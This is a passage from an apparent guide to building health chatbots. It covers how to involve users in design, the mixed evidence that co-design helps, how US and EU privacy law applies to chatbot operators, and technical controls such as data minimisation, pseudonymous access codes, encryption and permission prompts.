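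A small panel cannot represent 50,000 users statistically. If the invented health system picked eight users at random for its committee, it would have only about a 6% chance of missing a difficulty that affects 30% of users, but a 66% chance of missing one that affects 5%. Since one user in 500 is at acute risk in a given month, a random panel would almost never include anyone who had been through such a crisis while using the chatbot. The health system should therefore recruit by type of difficulty. It needs people who inject insulin, people who have lost some sight to diabetes, people who read the local language poorly, people who have stopped coming to appointments, and people who have recovered from a suicidal crisis. It can then use a survey to find out how common each difficulty is. Some of these people will never come to a meeting, so a researcher should offer to telephone them in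 the evening or visit them at home.

An operator should also decide early whose needs come first. Healthcare IT News' *A roadmap for designing more inclusive health chatbots* covers a University of Westminster study whose researchers advised developers to address conditions that disproportionately affect minoritised groups.

Participants do skilled work and should be paid for it. Jeon and colleagues paid $180 to each person who attended both days of their workshop. For the invented chatbot, 20 people in two-hour focus groups would contribute 40 hours. A committee of eight, with three two-hour workshops and eight one-hour meetings, would contribute 112. Thirty testers at three hours each would add 90, and two board members at two hours a month would add 48 over a year. The total is 290 hours, or $11,600 at an assumed rate of $40 an hour. A coordinator's salary would cost more. Jaiswal and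 colleagues recommend having a coordinator responsible for communication, ethics and continuity, and they consider fair pay essential even for small projects.

Talking about low mood or a frightening episode of low blood sugar can bring the experience back. Jeon and colleagues tested their programme on three young adults beforehand and had six experts review it. Their facilitators asked what "a friend" might want from a chatbot and what "another young person of color" would ask it, so participants could draw on their own lives without having to say they were doing so. Everyone used university accounts that did not store conversations or use them for training. The invented health system should also tell people the topics in advance, have a clinician on call during each session, telephone participants afterwards, and give full payment to anyone who leaves early. People in crisis need care and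 should not join a design committee until later.

The table sets out how the invented health system could divide the decisions.

| Stage | Users involved | What users decide | What the health system decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it fixes the purpose | 20, in four focus groups | Which problems matter most to them | Budget, and whether the chatbot gives support or care |
| Building | 8, on a committee with nurses and developers | Features and wording, by vote | Medical content and the signs of danger |
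| Testing | 30, for three weeks | Whether the chatbot is usable enough, against scores set beforehand | Whether it also passes the safety tests |
| After release | 2, on the governance board | Items for the agenda, with a right to written answers | Everything for which the law holds it responsible |

### Recording what happened to each request

Tokenism means inviting people and then using little of what they say. From the outside it is hard to detect. *Human-Centered Design Approaches in Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a 2022 review, notes that in all the studies it covered it was difficult to understand how users had influenced the design. A decision log solves this problem cheaply. Each entry gives the request, the decision, the reason, who decided, and what would reopen the question. These are invented entries for the diabetes chatbot:

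| Request | Decision | Reason | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger text and spoken replies | Adopted | Two committee members could not read the screen | Not needed |
| Ask what I want before giving advice | Adopted | Testers stopped reading after unwanted tips | Complaints rise |
| Show high readings in red | Refused for now | Marking a reading as abnormal could make the chatbot a medical device | The health system seeks device approval |
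| Tell me how much insulin to take | Refused; a button calls the diabetes nurse instead | Dosing is care | A fixed dosing algorithm has approval |
| Have a nurse answer at night | Refused | Cost | The next budget round |

The log of users' requests should include those the operator refused because of cost, although most operators would rather leave them out. Users may ask for more safety than the operator wants to pay for, and the board should see that. If the operator has adopted every request about colours and refused every request about staff, the log is good evidence of tokenism. The operator should send the log to everyone who took part, including people who came to only one focus group.

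### When users want both privacy and protection

Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026), in *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, addressed the harder question of how much a clinician should see. They held nine online workshops in Australia between March and August 2025 with 32 people aged 18 to 30. The workshops focused on Mia, a mental health chatbot that the team had built for professionals and wanted to adapt for young people. In five workshops, participants discussed the idea and saw a live demonstration. In the other four, participants used Mia themselves, and some tried to break it with vague problems or questions in other languages. The team revised Mia between workshops and showed each new version to new participants.

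Participants wanted Mia to be a guide that helps people find services, assess their needs and learn about treatment, and thought it would be wrong for it to act as a friend. They asked for an introduction explaining how it works and what happens to their data, and most preferred short answers with more detail on request. They also wanted to see the reasoning and evidence behind its recommendations, and the team changed the interface in response to their comments on transparency.

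On privacy, participants distinguished between the conversation and what the chatbot inferred from it. The conversation would stay private unless the user chose to share it, but clinicians would see the AI-generated summaries and recommendations, and any warning that the user was at risk. Participants reasoned that people write more honestly in private, but that clinicians still need enough information to step in.

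Giving clinicians summaries instead of full conversations is a useful compromise, but it protects users less than it seems to. A summary stating that a user has thought about suicide since losing a job reveals the most sensitive part of the conversation. If the clinician cannot read the original, the summary may also contain a mistake that nobody catches. Most participants thought users should be able to see what clinicians see, so the chatbot could show users each summary and let them correct it, which would reduce both problems. The compromise also depends on the setting. The workshops concerned a chatbot inside a youth service with its own clinicians, whereas in a mood app without clinicians, the company would see the summaries.

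The people in Poulsen's workshops were willing to take part in mental health research and tried prototypes only once. None was under 18, and the researchers note that people facing the most stigma were probably missing. Someone who avoids services for fear of being reported might draw the line between support and care differently.

In the summer of 2026, Jeon and colleagues held a two-day workshop on the US West Coast with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino young adults aged 18 to 24. Participants tested ChatGPT on problems such as parental pressure and immigration, and many found its advice generic. To fix this, one team designed a questionnaire on ethnicity, immigration history, household and personal "triggers", which the chatbot would use in all later conversations. One participant was willing to share "as much as possible", and one had accidentally typed her home address while discussing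 cooking ideas. Only one person named a privacy breach as a concern in the survey before the workshop, though several more raised AI privacy afterwards. When participants spoke of privacy, they mostly meant gossip among friends, and a chatbot felt safe by comparison.

An operator that simply followed these requests would collect a detailed file on each user. A better approach is to follow the order of the sessions. The researchers first let people say what they wanted, waited until the second day to explain harmful chatbot behaviour so as not to steer the answers, and then had participants revise their wish lists. An operator can likewise ask users what they want the chatbot to remember, explain what storage involves, and ask again before it designs the consent settings. In the questionnaire, it could ask about users' constraints instead of their identity. An answer such as "I can't discuss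 this with my family" is enough to prevent a good deal of bad advice and reveals much less than a family history.

### When users disagree, or ask for something unsafe

Participants in Jeon's workshop argued about whether a chatbot should offer care at all and did not reach agreement. One compared chatbot care to harm reduction for drug users and thought that even imperfect support could help somebody who has no insurance or lives with an abusive family. Another, backed by others, wanted chatbots to avoid sustained conversations about mental health and direct people to human help as soon as possible, "like a lighthouse".

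A vote would be a bad way to settle this, since most of the voters may always have had access to a doctor. The two sides had different users in mind. Somebody with mild low mood and a four-month wait for therapy is probably worse off if the chatbot ends the conversation, while somebody who is planning suicide needs a person immediately. One team's design began to account for this difference by assessing the user's risk first and adapting the guidance to it. Such an assessment may make the chatbot a medical device.

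Other requests are unsafe. Users of the diabetes chatbot will ask it for insulin doses, and some will ask it never to alert anyone, whatever they write. ChatPal's *Healthcare Chatbot Design Toolkit* (2022) recommends designing for the overlap between what users say they need, what professionals advocate and what AI does well. Professionals don't advocate insulin dosing by a language model, and language models don't do it well. The operator should still find out why users ask for it. Often the reason will be fear of going to sleep with a high reading when the clinic is closed, and a telephone line staffed at night would help with that.

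The operator should say at the first meeting which matters users cannot vote on, including legal duties, medical content and when the chatbot must treat someone as in danger. Users can accept this. Poulsen and colleagues report that their participants thought clinical standards, and not only users' preferences, should govern how a chatbot detects risk. If the operator overrules users after they have voted, they will reasonably conclude that the vote meant nothing.

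Users can still decide much about how a limit works in practice. One of Jeon's participants asked ChatGPT for help with grief and received a list of exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Several turns later, ChatGPT switched to crisis resources and referrals. Participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits at the start, before people had confided in them. Doing so takes little work and makes the chatbot safer.

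Pressure for an unsafe feature may also come from inside the project. *Examining Challenges to Co-Design Digital Health Interventions With End Users* (Duffy, Boroumandzad and colleagues, 2025) found that digital teams tend to judge a product by user experience and retention, and health teams by safety and efficacy. A product manager can therefore claim that users asked for a feature that keeps them chatting. The log helps here too, because it records whether they asked for it.

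### Whether participation makes chatbots better

Most people in the field expect involving future users in the design to help. *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health* reports an expert meeting's view that it should increase engagement and so improve outcomes. But the little evidence available doesn't show a clear benefit.

The largest comparison is a meta-analysis of health games, not chatbots. *Is Participatory Design Associated with the Effectiveness of Serious Digital Games* (DeSmet, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 games from randomised trials and measured each game's benefit over a control group in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ. Games that users had helped to design from an early stage changed behaviour by a tiny 0.075 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 (plausible range 0.15 to 0.89) for games that users had only tested.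 Participatory games also did less for players' confidence in their own abilities than games made with no user involvement.

The result counts against the claim that participation reliably strengthens a product, but it does not prove that participation weakens one. These trials randomised players, not the method of design, and teams that choose participation may differ from others in budget, skill or how hard their audience is to reach. Participation was associated with better results when users worked on rewards, levels and challenge, and with worse results when they co-designed characters and the game world. For a chatbot, this suggests spending more workshop time on what happens after a worrying message and less on the avatar's face.

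Newer comparisons are smaller or cruder. *Digital Interventions Targeting Parents to Improve Early Childhood Movement, Nutrition, and Sleep*, a 2026 review, found some evidence of effectiveness for 16 of 24 tools with some form of co-design (67%) and 10 of 14 without it (71%). One fewer success in the second group would have reversed the order, and the review counted even simple pilot testing as co-design. *The effects of co-designed physical activity interventions in older adults* could pool only two trials, with 433 people, and found no statistically significant effect on activity. The estimate favoured co-design, but the range around it included a small harm.

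Reviews of the wider literature mostly show why the effect of involving users remains uncertain. Fisher and colleagues found that 26 of their 29 studies reported changes to the tool, such as revised language, but they could not link later results to people's involvement. Findings on use and attitudes were positive, while those on symptoms were mixed. *An umbrella review on how digital health intervention co-design is conducted* covered 21 earlier reviews and rated all of them critically low in quality. *Co-Design Practices in Diet and Nutrition Research* found no study that had tested the effect of participation on outcomes and called for controlled trials. *Optimizing Participant Engagement in Cyberhealth Co-Design* cites two reviews that found participation can also bring misunderstandings, conflicts between users and developers, higher expectations among users and poorer data.

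None of these comparisons tested whether participation makes a health chatbot safer. Jaiswal and colleagues call their account of MARVIN descriptive and their recommendations provisional. A more modest claim is better supported, that participation can reveal faults experts might miss, such as advice to confide in a friend that assumes a culture where people talk easily about mental health. There is also a moral argument that people should have a say in a product that will handle their most private troubles, whether or not their involvement makes it more effective. Neither argument justifies citing an operator's workshops as proof that its chatbot is safe.

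Randomising whole products would be expensive because it would mean building the same chatbot twice, but operators could test single parts instead. The invented health system could have its committee write one version of the opening notice and its clinicians another. It could show each version to half of 2,000 new users, then ask them whether a nurse reads their messages. If 80% answered correctly after one version and 70% after the other, the sample would be easily large enough to detect the difference.

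## Finding out which privacy laws apply

Suppose a user of the invented diabetes chatbot types, "I've stopped taking my metformin because I can't face the day." The message reveals an illness, a medicine and probably depression. In the United States, its legal protection depends more on who runs the chatbot than on what the message reveals. If a hospital runs it, the federal health privacy law applies. If a consumer company offers the same chatbot, that law normally doesn't apply, and the user has to rely on consumer protection rules and her state's law. In the EU, the same data protection law covers both operators, although they will usually need different legal grounds for storing the message.

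### Hospitals and their contractors

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to health plans, most health care providers and the clearinghouses that process their claims. It also applies to their business associates, the contractors that handle identifiable patient information for them. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* explains that HIPAA protection depends on who holds the data. For example, HIPAA protects a pharmacy's list of someone's prescriptions, but not the same list in a discount app.

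Under HIPAA, staff at a hospital that runs the chatbot may read the user's sentence about metformin and use it to treat her, bill for her care and run the service without asking her permission. The hospital may also disclose the sentence in response to court orders and some police requests. The hospital needs her written authorisation to sell the sentence or use it for most kinds of marketing, and it must secure the data and tell her about breaches. If the hospital breaks these rules, she can complain to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), but HIPAA gives her no right to sue.

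Whether a developer is a business associate depends on whom it works for. HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016) describes a woman who downloads an app and enters her own glucose readings. HIPAA does not apply to the developer, even if a doctor recommends the app, the patient uses it to send the doctor a summary, or the hospital and the developer set up a secure data link at her request. It does apply if the hospital hires the developer, for instance to counsel patients remotely and add their entries to the hospital's records. If a developer supplies an app to a health plan and offers a separate version directly to the public, HIPAA covers only the health plan's version, as long as the developer keeps the two sets of data apart. People using near-identical apps could therefore have different rights.

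Language models usually add another contractor, because few hospitals run their own model. The chatbot sends each message, usually with the conversation so far, to a model provider, which needs a business associate agreement, a contract that commits it to HIPAA's requirements. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft typically offer no such agreement for their consumer tools, and offer one for only some enterprise tools. A clinician who uses an approved chatbot at work can lose that protection without noticing by opening the same chatbot on a personal phone.

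### Consumer companies in the United States

A consumer company that collects health information directly from users normally falls outside HIPAA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act under the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Act does not list what a company may do with health data. It works best against companies that break their privacy promises, so a company that promises little faces less legal risk. A charity with a mood chatbot may fall outside both laws, because the FTC Act mostly exempts nonprofits.

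The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records, and its current version has been in force since 29 July 2024 (Moen, 2026, *ai therapy apps and your privacy*). To count as a personal health record, a product must, among other things, have the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources. A chatbot that reads a glucose meter as well as the user's messages probably meets this test, while one that receives only typed text may not. Breaches include sharing data without the user's authorisation as well as theft by hackers. After a breach, the company must notify the users and the FTC, and in larger cases the media. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

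The FTC's 2024 rule still stands. The agency's *Rescission of Policy Statement* withdraws only a 2021 statement on health apps, which the agency says its later rulemaking superseded.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires a company to get consent before it collects health data beyond what it needs for the service the user requested. Sharing the data requires separate consent, and selling it requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. The act also covers inferences, so a label such as "probably depressed" counts as health data even if the user never mentioned depression. Nevada has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it, whereas users can sue companies under Washington's. Both laws exempt information that HIPAA already protects. Moen also describes a Utah law that bars suppliers of mental health chatbots, with some exceptions, from selling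 or sharing what users type.

HHS refers app developers to an online tool where they answer questions about their product and get a list of the federal laws that may apply, including device law and the rules on children's privacy. The tool does not replace checking state law.

### What the FTC has done so far

The best-known cases involve companies that sent health data to advertisers. GoodRx, a prescription discount service, told users that it would not share their prescriptions and health conditions, then shared them with Facebook and Google. In 2023, in its first case under the breach rule, the FTC obtained a $1.5 million penalty and a ban on GoodRx sharing health data for advertising.

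In the same year, the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, which the FTC used for refunds. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had given users' email addresses, IP addresses and health questionnaire answers to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest despite its privacy promises, according to Feedbagel's *FTC Finalizes $7.8 Million Penalty Against BetterHelp*, a summary of the agency's announcement. The FTC's order bans BetterHelp from sharing sensitive health data for advertising.

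In 2024, Cerebral, which offers mental health treatment online, settled FTC allegations that it had passed information on nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through tracking tools on its website and apps. Cerebral agreed to a $10 million penalty, but the FTC suspended all but $2 million because the company could not pay the full amount. It also agreed to pay $5.1 million in refunds over a separate allegation about cancelling subscriptions. The order bans Cerebral from using health information for most advertising.

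In all of these cases, the data left through ordinary advertising code and no language model was needed. A marketing team can add such code to a chat page in minutes without telling the people who built the chatbot. In July 2026, the FTC sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers for allegedly sharing patients' health data with advertisers, and the company called the claims "baseless", according to *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices* (Hughes, 2026). *FTC Lawsuit Signals Regulatory Linkage of Privacy and Consumer Protection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that California and Utah are also plaintiffs and that the suit includes claims about billing. The FTC has also barred a data company from selling data collected from phones when people visited hospitals, dialysis clinics or abortion clinics. Little stops other companies from selling such data, according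 to *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026).

The FTC has also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots from companies including Snap and X.AI. It asked the companies how they make money from user engagement, process what users type, and describe their data practices to users and parents. The inquiry is meant to gather information and does not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

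### Moving a hospital record into a consumer chatbot

Between January and March 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity launched health products that can each connect to users' medical records through an intermediary, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Usually, the hospital sends the user's record to the company at her request.

According to HHS, once an app that is neither a covered institution nor its contractor receives the record at the patient's direction, HIPAA no longer protects that copy, though it still protects the hospital's own. The hospital is not liable if the app later misuses or leaks the data. It generally may not refuse the transfer, even if the app will share the data for research or store it without encryption. If the patient wants the record sent by an insecure route, the hospital may warn her of the risk. But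 if the hospital provided the app or had someone build it, the developer is a business associate, and the hospital can be liable for what the app does with the record.

The rule gives patients control over their records, including the freedom to send them to recipients the hospital would not choose. But many patients will not realise that the transfer changes their rights. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*, the records then mix with consumer health information inside AI tools. A lab result from the clinic may end up in the same file as a message about feeling unable to face the day.

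HIPAA doesn't apply to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for linking medical records. But because the product combines hospital records with fitness data, it probably falls under the breach rule, and Washington residents have rights under state law that no change in company policy can remove. Users in states without such a law have far fewer rights. Critics have sometimes gone further than the law supports. The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* quotes Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who says that ChatGPT "is only bound by its own disclosures and promises" and that the company can change its terms at any time. The law firm Rivkin Radler writes in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* that internal policy rather than regulation governs the platform's data protection.

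Consumer law deals less well with police requests for health data. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle such requests or whether it would tell the user. He thought this particularly important for people who share reproductive health information.

### Serving people in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data, whoever holds it, and has stricter rules for health data. It applies to an American company if the company offers its chatbot to people in the EU. Health data is a broad category. In 2024 the EU's highest court held that it includes what customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online, even if the medicines don't require a prescription. A chatbot message in which a user mentions taking metformin, a diabetes drug, clearly qualifies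 too.

The GDPR prohibits operators from processing health data unless one of its exceptions applies. A hospital can normally rely on the exception for health care, which requires that someone with a duty of professional secrecy is responsible for the data. A consumer company usually has no such person, so it needs explicit consent from users, who can withdraw it.

Article 25 also requires data protection by design and by default. The operator has to build the limits into the product and, by default, process only the data needed for each purpose. For instance, if the invented chatbot can share conversations with a diabetes nurse, that feature should be off until the user turns it on, unless nurse review is part of the care she signed up for.

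Article 35 requires an impact assessment before an operator starts processing health data on a large scale, and 50,000 users a month would surely count as large scale. The operator describes what it will do with the data, explains why it needs to, identifies the risks to users and says what it will do about them. For the invented chatbot, one risk might be that a partner who shares the user's phone sees a notification about low mood. The notification could instead say only "You have a message." If a serious risk remains, the operator has to consult the data protection authority before it launches.

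Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A chatbot that decided on its own that a user did not need a nurse might be making such a decision, but lawyers still debate whether the safeguard applies in medical settings (Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, *Emerging shadow health systems*, 2026). The GDPR's rules also suit stored records better than they suit trained models (Li, *Patient rights and AI medical chatbots*). An operator can delete a user's sentence about metformin from a database when she asks, but it can't easily remove the sentence's influence from a model trained on her messages.

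Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main chatbot example so far is Italy's €5 million fine against the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator cited inadequate age verification. The regulator also found that the company had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it left out the EU, Switzerland and the UK. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik take this as a sign that providers expect trouble with European regulators, although OpenAI may have had other reasons.

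### The bill on selling what people tell AI systems

The *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* would bar data brokers from selling or sharing health and location data, and would bar anyone else from supplying brokers with such data. It defines health data to include "prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system" when these reveal that someone is looking for health information. It also covers inferred data. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a sponsor, says in a release from her office (*Warren, Scanlon to Renew Fight To Block Greedy Data Brokers*) that information people enter into AI systems must not be "exploited by the highest bidder".

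Under the bill, a court could fine a violator up to 15% of its parent company's revenue over the previous 12 months. The FTC, state attorneys general and affected individuals could all sue. The bill exempts uses that HIPAA permits, newsworthy information of legitimate public concern, and disclosures that the individual authorises in the detailed form HIPAA requires.

The definition of a data broker leaves a large gap because it covers only businesses that pass on data they did not collect directly from the people concerned. A chatbot company that collects the metformin sentence from the user herself is therefore not a broker. The bill would stop the company from selling the sentence to a broker, but not from using it to target advertising in its own product or selling it directly to a drug maker that does not resell data.

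Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the House version, H.R. 9482, on 25 June 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to U.S. Congress records. Warren introduced the Senate version, S. 4946, on 13 July. It went to the Commerce Committee, and the bill tracker Modern Action lists no action since. Neither version had a Republican co-sponsor at introduction. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

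Another bill, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act (S. 3097), has progressed further. The Senate health committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July, and it has been on the Senate's calendar since 4 August. It would extend HIPAA-style duties to health apps and similar companies and give users a right to have their data deleted within 30 days, but it would not let them sue. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, HHS and the FTC would have 18 months to write the rules, which opponents could then challenge in court.

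The two available accounts of the bill's notice requirement differ. The Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act* describes a duty to tell people that a record they move out of a hospital will lose HIPAA protection. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, an analysis by the health data company Sahha, finds that the committee removed the duty to tell app users that HIPAA does not protect their data from the text it sent to the full Senate. An operator can give app users that notice without waiting for Congress.

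### How much consent can justify

Most of these rules let a company do more with health data if the user agrees. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik think consent is a poor basis for this because companies know far more than users about what will happen to the data, and privacy policies do not correct this. Consent also affects more than the person who gives it. When millions of people link their records, a few companies gain influence over how whole populations interpret symptoms and seek care, and no individual can weigh that while setting up an app.

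The bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe illustrates the first problem. Customers had agreed to give the company their DNA data, and many were alarmed to learn that the data would be part of a bankruptcy sale. They could not have found out who the buyer would be, even by reading the policy carefully.

Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik therefore want stricter limits on secondary commercial uses, including profiling, targeted advertising and AI training. They would still let a company ask users for consent to AI training, provided the choice is separate and specific and the company offers no discount or extra service in return. This is a better form of consent, but asking separately does not help a user foresee what a future model will do with her messages.

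Others reply that strict bans would deprive users of useful services. People with few alternatives gain most from a free chatbot, and advertising may pay for it. Developers also learn from real conversations. In the invented example, only one conversation in 2,000 reveals acute risk, and a developer that could not study real conversations would have to train its detector on made-up ones. Some patients want to share their records for research, and a blanket ban would override their choice. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik partly agree. They write that such chatbots can make health information easier to reach and offer early guidance, and they do not want to prohibit the chatbots.

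The reply is much stronger for safety research than for advertising. A company can answer the metformin sentence without selling it, and the harm if an employer or insurer obtains it could last for years. A company that cannot run its chatbot without selling such data should charge users or find another sponsor. Better detection of danger does help users, so a separate request for consent to safety research is reasonable, with a limit on how long the company keeps the conversations. Consent also works better for choices whose results users can see, such as whether the chatbot remembers last month's readings.

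### The invented chatbot under two operators

The table shows how these rules apply to the invented chatbot when the health system's hospital runs it and when a consumer company offers it directly to the public.

| Decision | Hospital | Consumer company |
|---|---|---|
| Which US federal law to plan for | HIPAA | FTC Act, and the breach rule if the chatbot can draw on several sources, such as a glucose meter |
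| Which state laws to check | Rules on medical records; Washington's and Nevada's consumer health laws exempt data under HIPAA | Washington and Nevada, and probably Utah's chatbot law because of the talk about low mood |
| What to sign with the model provider | A business associate agreement before the first patient logs in | A contract that forbids reuse, so that the company can keep its own privacy promises |
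| Whether to allow advertising or sale | Only with the patient's written authorisation | No; keep advertising code off every page where users type |
| What to say when a user links a hospital record | HIPAA still applies | HIPAA will not protect this copy; say so before the transfer |
| What to prepare for users in the EU | The health care exception, with someone bound by secrecy in charge; an impact assessment | Explicit consent; an impact assessment |
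| Who can take action over a violation in the US | HHS and state attorneys general | The FTC and state attorneys general, and users themselves in Washington |

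## Limiting what the product collects, keeps and reuses

Privacy law governs what an operator may do with a user's messages, while technical controls determine what it can do with them and what a thief, a court or the company's next owner can obtain. Suppose a user of the invented diabetes chatbot connects her hospital record, which includes an HbA1c of 8.1%. (HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months.) When she asks about it, the chatbot quotes the number in its reply. The number may now be in the synced record, the conversation, the chatbot's memory of her and a supplier's log, and it may eventually enter the training data for a new model. Most controls protect only some of these copies.

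### Collecting less

Nobody can steal or sell information that the operator never collected. The invented health system should therefore list every item it wants to collect, name the feature that needs it, and drop any item that no feature needs. The chatbot needs dated glucose readings. It also needs a record of any severe kidney disease, because its answers on metformin could otherwise be dangerous. It doesn't need a home address or a list of contacts, and an age band is enough in place of a date of birth.

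Many health chatbots ask for more data than they appear to need. Yener, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can I Trust This Chatbot?*, audited 12 healthcare chatbot apps available in the United States, from a symptom checker with over 10 million downloads to an adviser with about 5,000. They opened test accounts and used each app for at least 20 minutes. Seven apps required an email address. Three asked for permission to track the user's activity across other apps or websites, which a chatbot does not need to answer health questions.

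A short sign-up form doesn't help much if the chat collects personal data anyway. Yener and colleagues note that even a simple question like "How are you feeling today?" can lead people to reveal all sorts of personal details. The mental health apps in their sample asked for more detail during the chat than the general health apps did, yet gave users no better privacy controls. Some apps also let users upload lab results or visit summaries, which usually include a name, date of birth and hospital number, so the operator gets these details even if its sign-up form didn't ask for them.

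The health system can reduce this by having software blank out the top of an uploaded document before storing it. It can also have the chatbot ask narrow questions where a narrow answer is enough, such as whether a reading was taken before breakfast. But it can't make people write less, and a chatbot that talks with users about low mood shouldn't try to.

### Access codes in place of names

If a chatbot must collect the conversation, it can at least avoid linking it to a named person. Lammert, Lammert and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI in Hereditary Cancer Care*, propose that patients sign in to a planned German chatbot with pseudonymised access codes. The chatbot is for people with harmful variants of the BRCA1 or BRCA2 genes, which greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It would explain their options while they wait for a specialist second opinion, which can take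 six to eight weeks.

A nurse could give the patient a random code, and the chatbot would file everything under it. The clinic would keep the list that matches codes to names on a different system, so somebody who copied the chatbot's database would get the conversations without the names.

Data stored under a code is pseudonymous, which is weaker protection than anonymity. Lammert and colleagues explain that EU law treats data as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if nobody can link it to an identifiable person. The clinic's list provides such a link, and so does free text. If a patient writes that she is 28, that her mother died of ovarian cancer at 42 and that she teaches at the only school in her village, her neighbours could identify her.

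The team also has not built a prototype of the design. It comes from two workshops in 2025 with 18 professionals, including oncologists, psychologists and data protection experts. No patients took part.

If a user tells the invented chatbot that she plans to kill herself tonight, a nurse who sees only a code can't telephone her. The health system could let the on-call clinical team open the list linking codes to names in such cases, and record each use. Developers and the company that supplies the language model would still not see names. But the operator would be able to identify users, and the chatbot should tell them this before they start writing.

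### A separate store for health chats

In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), published on 7 January, OpenAI offered a small group of users a separate space in ChatGPT for health conversations, with its own stored conversations, files and memories. ChatGPT could use information from ordinary chats, such as a recent house move, to make a health answer more relevant, but it would not carry health information back into those chats. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page for that version, wellness apps from other companies stayed off in the health space until the user enabled them there, even if they were already connected elsewhere in ChatGPT.

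Keeping health conversations separate from other chats prevents embarrassing leaks, such as a depression diagnosis affecting a draft job application. This matters more if the company sells advertising. A critic quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* said the separation had to be "airtight", especially as OpenAI began exploring advertising.

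The separate space protected only what users put in it, and over 70% of testers' health conversations took place elsewhere. In July OpenAI dropped the separation for new connections, letting ChatGPT draw on connected records in any chat with the user's permission. OpenAI said it did so because moving to a separate space added an unnecessary step.

That is a good argument against making users move their health conversations, but a weaker one for dropping the protections, which could have applied to health conversations wherever they took place. The January version of ChatGPT could already recognise a health conversation well enough to suggest moving it. For users who still want to keep these conversations separate, OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, suggests a separate project with memory confined to that project. Few people are likely to find that setting unless they look for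 it.

### What encryption hides, and from whom

OpenAI encrypts all ChatGPT conversations in transit and at rest, and adds further encryption for connected health information. Encryption in transit scrambles a message as it travels between the user's phone and the company's computers, so someone on the same café Wi-Fi cannot read it. Encryption at rest scrambles the stored copy, so someone who steals the disk cannot read it without the key.

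The operator holds the key to encrypted conversations because a language model cannot compute a reply to text it cannot read. Encryption at rest therefore does not hide a conversation from an employee with access, an attacker who has stolen that employee's login, or a court that orders the operator to hand it over, and it does not stop the operator from reusing the text. Messaging apps with end-to-end encryption avoid this problem because only the two people talking hold keys, but in a chatbot conversation the operator's computer is one of the two ends and so holds a key.

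Some data centres use processors that keep data encrypted even from the people who run the machines. This reduces the number of insiders who could read a message, but the operator's software still controls what is saved. A description such as "purpose-built encryption", which OpenAI used in January, is therefore less informative than knowing who can decrypt a conversation and whether the operator records each time somebody does.

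Some controls hide conversations only from other people who use the same phone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 20 October 2026 announce locked chats, which disappear from the chat history and search and open with a four-digit PIN or the phone's authentication. This helps someone whose partner picks up her phone. OpenAI says that locking a chat does not change the user's retention or model-improvement settings, so it does not limit what the company can do with the chat.

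### Permission prompts

A permission prompt asks the user for approval before the chatbot reads connected data. When OpenAI opened the July version to US users, ChatGPT asked each time by default, and the user could approve a single request or always allow access.

By September 2026 the default was looser. According to an earlier copy of OpenAI's help page, new health connections follow the user's general setting for plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services. Unless the user has changed it, that setting is "Allow low-risk actions". The four options, from strictest to loosest, are "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". Because the default is looser than "Allow read actions", most new users probably see no prompt before ChatGPT consults their records. They can change this in the settings. OpenAI also keeps extra checks for actions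 that could disclose health information through another plugin, such as sending a running partner a training plan based on the user's Apple Health data.

Even when a prompt is strict, people who see it every day stop reading it. The prompt also controls only whether the chatbot can read the record. Once the user approves, the chatbot copies her HbA1c into the conversation, where the rules for conversations apply instead of the rules for records.

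The hypothetical health system could ask once, at a calm moment, whether the chatbot may read the glucose log. After that, it could prompt only on the rare occasions when information is about to leave the chatbot, such as when a summary is ready for the diabetes nurse. This fits the wishes of Australian participants in Poulsen's workshops, who wanted private conversations and summaries that clinicians could see.

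### Deleting after 30 days

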